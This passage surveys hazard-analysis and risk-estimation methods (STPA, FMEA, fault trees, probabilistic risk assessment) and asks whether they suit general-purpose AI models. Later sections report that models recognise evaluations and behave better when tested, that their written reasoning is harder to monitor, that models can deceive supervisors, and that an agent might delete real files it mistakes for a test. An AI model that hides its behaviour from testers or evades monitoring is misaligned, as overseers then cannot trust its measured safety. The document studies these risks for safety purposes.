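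NRC staff who tried STPA reached a similar view. They found real flaws in digital controls that teams using traditional methods had missed, and they considered STPA a suitable complement to existing regulation.

A survey of this kind can't distinguish a method that finds hazards from one that only makes people feel thorough. Suppose a team spends a month analysing the hospital's dosing tool and adds nothing to the list of known hazards. The tool may be safe, or the team may have looked in the wrong places. The managers will probably feel reassured either way, but they have learned very little unless they know how often such a team finds a hazard that is there. Recording what the managers believed before the analysis and what they changed because of it would be more informative.

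### When an analysis fails

Thomas and Young describe a government-funded STPA project in which a talented team of engineers analysed an important information system over several years, with disappointing results. Auditors compared the work with J3307, a March 2025 standard that sets out what an analysis must include to count as an STPA. They used a scale from 0 (not addressed) to 3 (fully addressed). Of the 70 items, 57 scored 0, ten scored 1, one scored 2 and two did not apply.

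They blamed the lack of an experienced facilitator, formal training and a plan for the work. They note that the standard helped to explain a failure that people might otherwise have blamed on the method itself. This is partly fair, because a team that skips most of the steps has not tested STPA. But the standard did not exist for most of the project, so the team could not have followed it.

If supporters credit STPA when an analysis succeeds and blame the team when it fails, no result will count against the method. An organisation deciding whether to use STPA also needs to know how well it works for the staff it has. Google found that people had great difficulty learning to draw a useful control structure in a two-day workshop. Thomas and Young recommend two to five days of training and a facilitator for the first project. They cite a US Air Force team that followed this advice and needed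 only one or two weeks to apply STPA before the flight test of an aircraft flown by AI.

Auditors could use J3307 to score how well a team had followed STPA before anyone compared the team's findings with the real flaws. If a well-executed analysis then missed the flaws, that would count as a failure of STPA rather than of the team.

### Whether two analysts find the same hazards

*Scoping, tailoring, and abstraction refinement in the hazard assessment process* (2024), a set of NASA slides, calls hazard analysis "a guided human enumeration". People answer the questions that the method supplies, so two competent teams could follow the same steps and produce different lists of hazards.

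Thomas and Van Houdt report some evidence that STPA gives consistent results. Researchers later gave the Rolls-Royce engine control to other people with standard STPA training, who consistently found the known flaws, including the catastrophic one. The teams could still have disagreed about most of the other flaws.

Disagreement is useful, because it gives a rough idea of how many hazards everyone has missed. Suppose that two teams analyse the hospital ward separately. The first finds 40 hazards and the second finds 30, of which 20 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's hazards. If it found half of *all* the hazards, its 30 imply a total of

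40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The two lists together contain 50 different hazards, so about ten remain unfound. If the lists had only six hazards in common, the same calculation would give a total of 200, and the two teams together would have found 64 of them.

The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will find the obvious hazards, and people with the same training tend to overlook the same things. Both effects increase the overlap between the lists and make the estimate too low, so a hospital should treat it as a minimum. Even so, a second analysis would give the hospital an estimate that a single list cannot provide.

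Someone also has to decide when two entries describe the same hazard. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that compares analyses by different language models. At first the tool matched entries by their identifiers, and it reported total disagreement when two models had only used different names for the same controller. The researchers then matched entries by the words they shared. A third technique, which compares meanings, gave agreement rates 43 to 61 percentage points higher than word matching did. A study of human analysts would also need a matching rule, and the choice of rule could change its result just as much.

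### Language models as hazard analysts

Language models make it easy to repeat an analysis many times. Tetteh and colleagues built a tool, Constitutional Meta-STPA, in which ordinary software creates an empty entry for every combination of controller, command and kind of unsafe control action. The model must fill each entry or explain why it does not apply. This prevents the model from skipping a category, but the model can still fill an entry badly or leave a controller out of the control structure.

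The researchers first gave the tool three conventional systems: automatic emergency braking for cars, an infusion pump, and a drone's automatic landing. Given the same instructions, GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. Repeated runs of the same model mostly gave similar totals. No one checked the entries against known flaws, so the larger number could reflect a more thorough analysis or a more repetitive one. All five models tested on these systems date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

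In the main experiment, the researchers used the tool to analyse itself. They had written 29 principles for such safety tools, 21 about the content of an analysis and eight about managing the tool, such as keeping a log of every request to the model. A pair of stronger models "recovered" 18 of the content principles and all eight management principles. A weaker pair recovered 12 content principles and three management principles.

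The researchers wrote search patterns for each principle, and an analysis got credit if a program found matching words in its hazards, unsafe control actions or constraints. One analysis of the braking system earned a point for a management principle because it mentioned failures that "were reported" before a release. The models that got these scores also had the 29 principles in their instructions, so "recovered" overstates the result.

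The scores do, however, reflect the kind of system being analysed and not just the models' instructions. Over three runs without any principles, the weaker pair matched an average of 4.7 of the eight management principles, compared with 3.0 when it had all 29. When the tool analysed ordinary hardware with the full set, it matched almost none. The stronger pair also matched all eight on a different software tool, whose description did not mention logs or fixed model versions. But the scores don't show whether the models found the hazards that matter, because the researchers wrote the principles, the patterns and the tool.

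Another experiment used 20 requests designed to elicit bad practice from the tool, such as inventing a safety standard or leaving out a kind of unsafe control action. Adding the 21 principles about content to the tool's instructions raised its average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. This is good evidence that specific instructions make a model's analysis more careful, though it can still miss hazards.

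Tetteh and colleagues also withdrew a result. An early run had suggested that the strongest set of principles caused a sudden jump in the number recovered. They reported that the jump disappeared when they repeated the experiment with fixed settings. Repeating it with human teams could have taken months, and perhaps nobody would have done it.

Mylius cites a 2025 paper by Graydon and Lehman, which concludes that people should treat safety arguments written by language models as experimental until research shows that they are valid. He expects newer reasoning models to become much more reliable. Blind trials could show whether they are, as long as the models' training data did not describe the accidents used. That condition would rule out many of the best-documented accidents, including the 737 MAX crashes.

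### What a better trial would need

Machine learning researchers agree on a test before they know which method will do best on it, and safety engineers could do the same for hazard analysis. They would need a few dozen systems whose flaws were discovered in use but never became widely known. An independent group would list each system's known flaws and randomly assign methods to teams. Every team would get the same number of hours, and one would hold an unstructured discussion, to show how much the formal methods add. The organisers would publish the misses and false alarms as well as the successes, and count flaws that could kill someone separately from those that only waste time.

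The main obstacle to this test is probably that companies would have to disclose embarrassing flaws. The test would also share some weaknesses of benchmarks. Its answer key would contain only flaws that had already come to light, so a team that found a real hazard not on the list would be marked down for a false alarm. Once the systems became known, consultants could train people to do well on them.

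Even a perfect score would show only that a method finds hazards. To show that it prevents accidents, researchers would have to count accidents, and there are too few of them. Suppose an industry averages two serious accidents a year and a new method halves the rate. About one year in four would still have two or more by chance. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 95% confidence level, researchers would need about 24 years of records from before the change and 24 from after. By then the industry would be using different machines under different rules, so the two periods would be hard to compare.

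## Attempts to calculate the probability of AI harm

Serious reactor accidents are also too rare for nuclear engineers to estimate their probability by counting them. Engineers instead calculate it from smaller failures, which happen often enough to measure, using a method called probabilistic risk assessment. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method's first large-scale use to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

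The method combines fault trees with event trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a leaking pipe, and branches at each safeguard, which either works or fails. The analyst needs a probability for every branch and can often get it from a fault tree.

Suppose that a cooling pipe springs a serious leak once in 100 years of operation. A pump should then start, and if it doesn't, the operators must open an emergency valve. The pump has failed to start in 3 of 1,500 routine tests (0.002), and its power supply is down 0.1% of the time (0.001). Either problem is enough to stop it, so a small fault tree gives 0.003. In simulator exercises, operators open the valve too late one time in ten. The branch where everything fails therefore has a yearly frequency of

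0.01 × 0.003 × 0.1 = 0.000003

or about once in 330,000 years. Nobody has watched a reactor for that long, but every number in the calculation comes from something people did observe. The tree also has to be right. If the valve runs on the same power supply as the pump, the true figure is four times as high.

### Why software has no failure rate of its own

Pumps wear out, and two identical pumps usually fail at different times. A programming mistake, however, is in every copy of the software from the first day, and every copy will go wrong in the same situation. A second computer running the same program on the Mars Polar Lander would have shut down the engines at the same moment as the first.

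IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic ones and counts all software faults as systematic. At its strictest level, a safety function that runs continuously must have less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. Hardware engineers show they meet this target by adding up the failure rates of the components. For software, the same level calls for stricter methods, such as formal specifications, more thorough testing and more independent assessment.

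ISO 26262 adapts this approach to road vehicles. Engineers grade each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver could prevent it. The grade then determines how rigorously they must develop the software.

Following such a process shows that the engineers took care, but not how often the program will fail. Software does have a failure frequency in practice, because the situations that expose a mistake come up unpredictably. That frequency depends on both the program and its surroundings, so it can change when a car maker sells the same car in another country.

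Learned components fit this scheme badly. A camera system that misses 0.1% of pedestrians has no worn part, and its code may contain no mistake. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, not performance limits, so a car could comply with it and still hit someone the camera did not recognise.

ISO 21448 (2022), the standard for "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. They occur because the specification or the performance falls short, or because people misuse the system in a foreseeable way. Engineers look for *triggering conditions*, such as low sun or, as in Tempe, a person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. They address known hazardous situations by improving the system or restricting its use, and test widely to find unknown ones. The manufacturer has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable and justify that decision.

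Restricting the use of a system can bring the original problem back. The National Academies give the example of a car that may drive itself only in good weather. The car needs something to recognise fog, and if that is another learned component, it will make mistakes too.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends both automotive standards to AI components. It adds requirements for choosing and checking training data, arguing from evidence that the component is safe enough, and monitoring it once the cars are on the road. Like ISO 21448, it has engineers plan for a component that will sometimes be wrong, and it gives no general failure rate for learned components.

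### Bands instead of rates

A car maker can count how often its cars encounter pedestrians. General-purpose models have no comparable count, so *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses broad bands instead of measured rates.

Assessors go through a catalogue of a system's "aspects", which include its capabilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. For each aspect, they ask what harm would become possible if that aspect were as strong as plausible and the others stayed the same. They consider harm from incompetence, where the system fails at something people want, and harm from competence, where it succeeds at something people don't want.

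They then write out how the harm would come about and estimate each step. In a simple case, the probability of harm is

P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

Assessors can use test results, attempts to break the system's safeguards, theory or expert judgement, and must record which they used and what they assumed. They place the result in one of nine likelihood bands, ranging from odds of up to 1 in 10 down to anything rarer than one in a trillion. They also assign the harm one of six severity levels, and a table converts each combination of likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9.

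Probability bands avoid false precision, but the uncertainty grows when assessors multiply them. If each of three steps has a probability between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, the product could be anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million.

The final report card shows the highest risk level in each group of aspects, so that harmless scenarios can't dilute a dangerous one. This hides how the risks from separate scenarios add up. Ten scenarios with a probability of 1 in 1,000 each have a combined probability of about 1 in 100, but the report card would still show the level for 1 in 1,000. To notice this, readers would have to consult a second output, which counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood.

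In April 2025 the tool was an early spreadsheet undergoing its first user tests. Expert reviewers liked how it splits up complex scenarios and records uncertainty, and they asked for exercises to calibrate assessors beforehand. Calibration seems important because two assessors who place the same step one band apart may have estimates that differ by a factor of ten or more.

### SaferAI's models of cyber misuse

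SaferAI, the organisation that scored companies' safety frameworks, chose a narrower subject with more data. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from simple phishing to espionage by states. For each one, they estimated the expected damage in a year:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

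They divided the probability of success into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They first used crime figures, case studies and security companies' reports to estimate every factor for a world without useful AI.

No such figures exist for how much AI helps at each stage, so the team asked experts to estimate this using benchmark tasks. Experts looked at a task from one of two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, and estimated what a factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could complete that task. The team approached 43 experts, and nine took part. These nine covered only one scenario, ransomware against small businesses. It had ten factors and five levels of task difficulty, so each expert had up to 50 sets of estimates to make before a group discussion and a second round.

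Because this takes weeks or months, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated the other eight scenarios, playing the roles of five experts. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values. The team then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from the estimates to produce a range of possible totals.

With the AI available in autumn 2025, the expected damage was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It was higher still for a hypothetical AI system that could complete every task in both benchmarks. None of the four factors drove the increase in every scenario.

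In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the expected damage fell. The language model's explanation was that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues found another cause in how the model expressed uncertainty. Suppose an attack usually does $1 million of damage but does $100 million one time in ten, which makes the average $10.9 million. Replacing this distribution with a narrow, symmetrical range around $2 million cuts the average by more than four-fifths, so the lower figure may not reflect a judgment that attacks will do less harm.

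Both experts and the language model made estimates for the ransomware scenario. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the probabilities and quantities were multiplied together, the experts' estimate of the increase in harm was sometimes more than ten times the model's. The estimates for the eight scenarios that only the model assessed may therefore be too low. The experts were not always consistent. One gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

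Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which also tests language models as panels of experts, cites an earlier study in which the models' ratings agreed only moderately with people's. Jackson and colleagues add that the method is circular, because language models estimate the danger of systems like themselves.

### A 2026 update

Estimates based on benchmarks go out of date quickly. By July 2026, the best models scored about 93% on Cybench, too high for the benchmark to be a useful indicator. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) relied mainly on a simulated company network instead, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. No model from before 2026 had completed one. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. With only ten attempts, a result of 2 in 10 is compatible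 with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%.

Anterola and colleagues used SaferAI's method to estimate how much harm a model would add under different kinds of access. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose most of the other inputs themselves and describe the results as illustrative. By their estimate, a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of expected harm a year if anyone could use it.

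About 73% of this harm came from common crimes such as phishing, against which defenders can use AI too. The main estimate does not account for this defence, so the researchers also calculated what would happen if it prevented some of the harm from these crimes.

| Share of the harm from common crimes that defenders prevent | Total added harm per year |
|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| 25% | $55.5 billion |
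| 50% | $43.1 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion |
| All | about $18 billion |

They compared these totals with the $1 billion in California's definition of a catastrophic risk. To get below that amount, a company would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what the public would have. The exact percentage means little, but the main estimate would have to be 68 times too high for the total for public access to fall below $1 billion.

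The comparison is weaker than the arithmetic because California's figure refers to a single incident, whereas the estimate adds up a year of mostly small crimes, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. The $67.9 billion total could be a serious social cost without including any catastrophe.

They also applied the method to biological risk but did not calculate an overall estimate because the evidence was too limited. Most existing tests measure a model's knowledge, and there are no agreed tests for the later, practical stages.

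Some researchers ask experts to estimate the probability of an outcome directly instead of splitting it into steps. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how likely different severities of harm were over five years, under two scenarios, for risks ranging from discrimination to failures of AI systems. This method works even for risks that nobody can break down into steps, but it makes it harder to find out why experts disagree.

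### How small disagreements multiply

A hypothetical attack has six steps, all of which must succeed. One expert thinks an attacker who reaches a given step has a 30% chance of completing it, and another thinks the chance is 50%.

0.3⁶ ≈ 0.0007

0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016

Neither expert would find the other's estimate for any single step unreasonable, but their overall probabilities differ by a factor of 21. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, the first expert expects less than one success and the second expects about 16.

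The two experts can still agree that a safeguard halves the total probability if it halves the chance of success at one step. The first expert can also use the calculation to see what kind of AI to worry about. An AI system that raised one step from 30% to certainty would multiply the total by 3.3, while one that raised every step from 30% to 50% would multiply it by 21. So a tool that helps a little with every step could be more dangerous than one that does a single step perfectly.

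Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose half of all attackers can complete all six steps and the other half can't complete any. Each step alone has a 50% success rate, and multiplying those rates gives 0.016, but the actual probability that an attacker completes all six steps is 0.5.

Murray and colleagues asked their experts to assume success at the previous step, which accounts for part of the dependence between steps. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models nevertheless treat their inputs as independent, although an AI system that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at others. Modelling these dependencies takes a lot of work, because ten inputs form 45 pairs.

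### The dispute over numbers

Supporters of these calculations object that the thresholds in safety frameworks don't measure risk. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra describes what the model can do, but not how much harm to expect or how much the safeguards reduce it. A company or regulator could compare an estimate of the remaining risk with a level that society is willing to tolerate.

Numbers also show where people disagree and by how much. The two experts in the example can go through the six steps, find those where their estimates differ most, and look for evidence about them. If they had both called the risk "moderate", they might never have noticed a twentyfold difference. Murray and colleagues give this as a reason for publishing figures that they don't yet trust.

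Carlucci and colleagues considered the approach for loss of control and rejected it. Loss of control has no standard breakdown into stages, as cyberattacks do, so two teams might multiply probabilities for different stages. There has also been no catastrophe of this kind from which to estimate a baseline, and tests of what a model would do if it had the chance are too immature to provide reliable inputs.

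The lack of catastrophes so far is weak evidence that they are unlikely. By the same calculation as for a perfect benchmark score, five years of using capable AI agents without a catastrophe would still be compatible with a probability of catastrophe as high as 45% a year.

Smaller incidents, such as the one that led to OpenAI's September pause, could provide some of the missing data. A company that recorded every such incident could estimate how often each safeguard works, much as a nuclear plant does with its pumps. But an agent trying to avoid detection might behave quite differently from one that wasn't.

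Analysts estimating the risk of misuse can get some idea from crime figures of how many people intend to do harm. To estimate the risk of loss of control, they would need the probability that the AI system itself attempts something harmful. This is harder to estimate because they would have to infer it largely from tests, and a system may behave differently when it recognises a test.

Some researchers have contributed to both sides. Jakub Kryś of SaferAI worked on both the cyber models and Carlucci's paper, and he, Wisakanto and Murray are among Jackson's co-authors. The two sides disagree mainly about which risks are ready to be quantified.

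Estimates of the probability of AI harm are difficult to check even for cyberattacks, because victims often keep quiet and nobody systematically records whether the attackers used AI. Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with actual floods, but models of AI catastrophes are meant to help prevent the events that would test them. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, suggest building several models and checking whether they rank safeguards in the same order, even if their estimates of total risk differ. Agreement would be less convincing if the models relied on the same few experts and benchmarks, which is likely while both are scarce.

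Every such model also leaves out some ways harm could happen, so participants in the workshop thought that many current methods give a lower bound on the risk. Adding a tenth kind of attack to a calculation that covers nine could push the total risk over a tolerable limit, but it can't bring the total back under one. A partial calculation can therefore support restricting an AI model more easily than releasing it, provided that the calculation doesn't overstate the harm in some other way. The main estimates by Murray and by Anterola may do so, because they leave out what defenders gain from AI.

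## Whether the methods' assumptions hold for general-purpose models

Engineers developed FMEA, fault trees and STPA for systems such as missiles, aircraft and chemical plants, where someone had decided what each part should do. Analysts of those systems could usually make six assumptions that may not hold for a general-purpose model. The three methods depend on these assumptions to different degrees.

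| Assumption | What FMEA needs it for | What fault trees need it for | What STPA needs it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts can list the system's functions | The starting list | The parts that appear in the tree | Little, because it lists commands instead |
| They know how people will use the system | Severity scores | The top event | The control structure |
| The design stays fixed during the analysis | Every row about a part that changes | Probabilities, and sometimes the tree itself | Loss scenarios, and sometimes the control structure |
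| They can inspect each controller's picture of the world | Little | Little | Loss scenarios |
| A part behaves the same in a test as in use | Occurrence and detection scores | Probabilities | Checking that new requirements work |
| People agree on what counts as a loss | Severity scores | The choice of top event | The first step |

### Listing what a model can do

Nobody can read a language model's functions from its design the way a designer can read an infusion pump's functions from its drawings. Khlaaf (2023) explains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf, who was also the lead author of the Codex framework, concludes that FMEA and fault trees do not suit AI systems. Both methods come from hardware, where failures are random, whereas a model's errors are systematic, like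 those of other software. The usual ways of building confidence in software, such as proving that a program meets its specification, do not carry over to learned models either.

This is a good argument against occurrence scores and probabilities, but a weaker one against using FMEA as an organised list of failure modes. The nuclear medicine team in Bern carried out an FMEA by treating its model as a single component, and a hospital could do the same with a language model whose function is to suggest doses.

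However, a language model keeps all its other abilities when a hospital uses it for one purpose. Suppose engineers connect the dosing model to the ward's messaging system so that it can ask the pharmacy what is in stock. The model can then also place an order, cancel somebody else's, or persuade a pharmacist to make an exception. An FMEA that lists the function as "asks about stock" will include none of these actions.

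Analysts who lack a list of a model's functions can use methods that don't require one, such as scenario analysis and the fishbone method. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and included both methods among ten that AI companies could use for catastrophic risks. In scenario analysis, a team imagines how the future might develop and looks for the risks in each version. In the fishbone method, the team starts from a harm and repeatedly asks how it might occur.

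STPA is also among the ten. Koessler and Schuett "encourage" companies to use it, but "strongly recommend" three others: classifications of risks, structured rounds of expert forecasting, and grids that combine likelihood with severity. They excluded methods designed for hardware reliability, and suspected that fault trees would be too simple on their own. Carlucci and colleagues rejected fault trees partly because the method assumes an identifiable triggering event. There may be no such event when a company gradually stops checking its agents' work.

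Koessler and Schuett say that their ten techniques are not sufficient. Companies also need to evaluate what a model can do and what it tends to do. The Codex team tested its model first and analysed hazards afterwards. But testers usually look for abilities they suspect the model has, so the tests and the analysis can both miss an ability that nobody suspects.

### Knowing how people will use it

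Khlaaf's main proposal concerns the second assumption. Makers of self-driving cars specify an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the car should work properly. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Khlaaf wants the same for AI systems, including a description of the application, the people involved, how harm could arise, and which groups it might affect most. Analysts would then assess a general-purpose model separately for each intended use, just as aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs rather than vehicles in general.

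She also writes that the Codex framework's list of hazard sources was too general to give analysts a systematic way of finding hazards, and that it was unclear how they should apply the list across many uses.

Without a defined domain, Khlaaf considers the risk of a general-purpose model intractable to evaluate, because there are too many applications. A rough count helps to locate the difficulty. Her scheme lists 17 areas of application, from conservation to law, and nine roles for a person involved in the system's decisions. That makes 153 combinations. If each took 11 hours, about as long as each analysis of the text-to-image system, one analyst could cover them all in

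153 × 11 = 1,683 hours

or roughly a working year, which a large company could easily afford. But "human health" includes both the hospital's dosing tool and an app that suggests stretching exercises. An analysis at that level would never get as far as the out-of-date weight. The number of uses becomes unmanageable only at the level of detail where hazard analysis is most useful.

The hospital is therefore better placed than the model's maker to analyse the dosing tool, because it knows who weighs the patients and who reads the screen. It would still need the maker to tell it what changed in the latest version and which errors other hospitals have reported.

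Specifying a domain also does not keep users inside it. Suppose the maker permits medical questions for study but not for treatment, and someone asks for the right dose for a 60-kilogram patient. A student preparing for an exam and a nurse at a bedside could type the same words, and no improvement to the model would let it distinguish between them using the question alone. The maker could require hospitals to register or offer them a separate service, but a nurse in a hurry may still use the ordinary chatbot on her phone. People who intend to misuse a model will leave its domain deliberately.

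### Analysing a design that keeps changing

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes a model's tests and safeguards, appeared on 3 September. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra followed in October, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. These four documents appeared within 75 days. They cover several models, so a customer who uses only one will see fewer changes. Still, Google's first pilot of STPA took two part-time engineers five months, twice as long as the period in which all four documents appeared.

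Some of an earlier analysis remains useful when the model is updated. On the ward, the drug committee, the nurse, the pump and most of the control structure stay the same. The analysts could mark the entries that depend on the model's behaviour and review only those after each update. They could also keep a fixed set of difficult cases, such as records that give weight in pounds, and rerun them on each new version.

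Those cases cover only the hazards that the analysts already know. A more capable version may introduce a new hazard, for example by explaining its wrong suggestions so well that the nurse stops questioning them. The hospital could ask the maker to keep the old version running, but then the old version's faults would remain too.

A system can also change through its own use. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) gives the example of software that predicts where crimes will happen. Suppose that two districts have 100 offences each, but the police send 60% of their patrols to the first and so record 60 offences there and 40 in the second. After engineers retrain the software on these records, it predicts that the first district will have 60% of the crime and recommends sending 60% of the patrols there. The next month's records match the prediction, even though the districts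 have equal crime, so an analyst has to include the patrols in the system to notice the error.

Dobbe, who later helped write the PHASE guideline, recommends that organisations keep checking their original analysis through audits, incident investigations, and systems for reporting problems. Dobbe notes that people often avoid using these reporting systems because they find them confusing, nobody follows up, or they fear that someone will use the report against them.

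### Inspecting a controller's picture of the world

In the last step of STPA, analysts ask what each controller treated as true when it gave a command. They could answer exactly for the airliner in Moscow, because engineers could look up the condition its software used to determine that the plane was on the ground. A language model represents a patient through a great many internal quantities that nobody designed, and none of them is labelled as the patient's weight.

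Analysts have always had to deal with people, who are opaque too. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, use this to argue for applying STPA to AI. They point out that humans and AI models are both "grown" and can both deceive their supervisors. Analysts have also applied STPA to organisations in which one chief executive directs thousands of people who can together do far more than the executive alone. Barrett and colleagues concede that AI may differ in its speed and in the scale on which it could deceive.

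An analyst can at least ask the nurse what she saw. An analyst can also question a language model, and many models write out their reasoning before answering, but this written reasoning is becoming a worse source of information. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

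For years, the main goal of Lindsey's team at Anthropic was to fully understand the mechanisms inside models. The team now puts more effort into work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by December 2025, when it published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A complete explanation of a model's mechanisms may eventually be possible, but a hazard analysis should not assume that one will be available soon.

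Engineers may be able to get a partial view of a model's reasoning. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text. If this worked well enough, the ward's engineers could check whether the model was reasoning about a patient who weighs 60 kilograms or one who weighs 80. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. A wrong translation can read as smoothly as a correct one. The translator is also a model, and it could share a weakness with the model it translates, as the ward's checker might.

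Much of STPA works without any of this. To find the out-of-date weight, analysts needed to know only what the record contained at 9.00 and when it changed. They can examine all of the model's inputs and outputs, but they cannot explain why the model would calculate with 80 kilograms when the record shows 60 throughout. They can still write "the model uses the wrong weight" as a loss scenario and require an independent check of the result, but they can't say when the error is likely to occur.

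The difficulty also depends on the kind of model. Rismani and colleagues stress that learned systems differ greatly in how opaque they are. People can interpret a linear model, such as the one that predicts sepsis, so this assumption fails much more for generative models than for learned systems in general.

### Testing a model that may recognise the test

People, unlike pumps, often work more carefully when someone is watching, and Dobbe warns that organisations may change their behaviour when they expect an audit. Language models now raise the same problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* reports more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra can tell when someone is evaluating it. In separate research, OpenAI states that such awareness has already influenced the results of tests that judge a model's alignment by its behaviour.

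The effect on a failure rate could be large. Take the extreme case of a model that behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. Then

measured failure rate = (1 − share of tests recognised) × real failure rate

Suppose a model fails in 1% of real cases but never fails in a test it recognises. If it recognises 90% of the tests, the testers will measure a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the real rate. If it recognises 99%, they will measure 0.01%. More tests of the same kind would only make the wrong figure more precise. The real error may be much smaller, because a model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave better in it, but the testers could not correct for the error without knowing how much the model's behaviour changes.

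This error carries over directly into occurrence scores and fault-tree probabilities. It affects STPA less at first, because analysts record a hazardous command whether or not anyone has seen the model give it. They can also treat the problem as a faulty process model, in which the AI system is wrong about its own situation. In one possible loss scenario, an agent deletes real files because it mistakes them for part of an exercise. Anthropic's instructions had encouraged the same mistake in the security tests it reviewed in September.

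The obvious remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use, for example by building them from records of real tasks. But more realistic tests can more easily affect the real world, as the false police tip showed. Cutting the tests off from the internet, as Anthropic did afterwards, makes them safer but probably easier to recognise.

Developers can also look for signs of recognition in a model's reasoning or internal activity, but this depends on the imperfect tools that Lindsey describes. If they monitor the model in ordinary use instead, they will find problems only after people have encountered them. On 9 September, OpenAI added to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

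### Agreeing on what counts as a loss

Everyone on the hospital ward agrees that a fatal overdose is a loss. Rismani and colleagues observe that people have traditionally applied STPA to technologies with similar agreement about losses, such as aircraft, whereas the harms of AI are contested and depend on the context. For example, an artist may regard an image generator's refusal to draw a living politician as a loss, while the politician may regard the picture itself as one.

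STPA can partly handle a case where some people complain if the system draws a picture and others complain if it doesn't. Analysts can list both complaints as losses, but they then get two contradictory safety constraints, that the system must draw the picture and that it must not, and the method has no step for deciding which takes priority. In FMEA, a team has to settle on one severity score for each failure, so the analysis doesn't show the conflict.

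The hazards an analysis finds can depend on whom the analysts ask. Dobbe describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many families fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. Dobbe argues that analysts would naturally have found this hazard if they had considered how a false accusation affects a family. This is easier to say in hindsight, but families could have helped write the list of losses before anyone used the system. Officials would then have had to explain what protected a family from a wrong classification.

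The case also illustrates Khlaaf's distinction between safety and *alignment*, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match human values. She treats alignment as a kind of system requirement, a statement of what somebody wants the system to do. Safety concerns the harm to others that can follow even when the system does it. For example, a fraud detector could do what its owners intend and still ruin people it flags by mistake. Many AI researchers use "alignment" more broadly, to include avoiding such harm, so the disagreement is partly about terminology. Her practical point still holds, because confirming that a model follows its instructions does not establish whom those instructions could hurt.

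People who agree that an outcome is bad may still rank it differently, depending on how it affects them. The theft of a company's model is a loss of intellectual property for the company, but for everyone else it may mean that a dangerous model is spreading without control. Carlucci and colleagues considered only the company's losses, because including society's would have made the analysis too diffuse to produce usable requirements. The drawback is that a company could rate a hazard by its own losses, even if the harm to society would be greater.

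Dobbe warns that system safety methods always impose power relationships, because someone decides where the system's boundary lies and which losses count. He wants vulnerable people to take part in those decisions. This is practical for a hospital ward, but a general-purpose model affects people in so many countries and situations that no group of representatives could speak for them all.

### When nobody can bound the model's behaviour

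In most of these repairs, analysts examine what surrounds the model when they cannot list, explain or reliably test what is inside it. Dobbe defends this on principle, arguing that safety belongs to the whole system and that no choice about the model alone can secure it. On this view, engineers should expect the model to fail and should examine the measures that take effect when it does. An opaque model is a reason to analyse the system around it more thoroughly.

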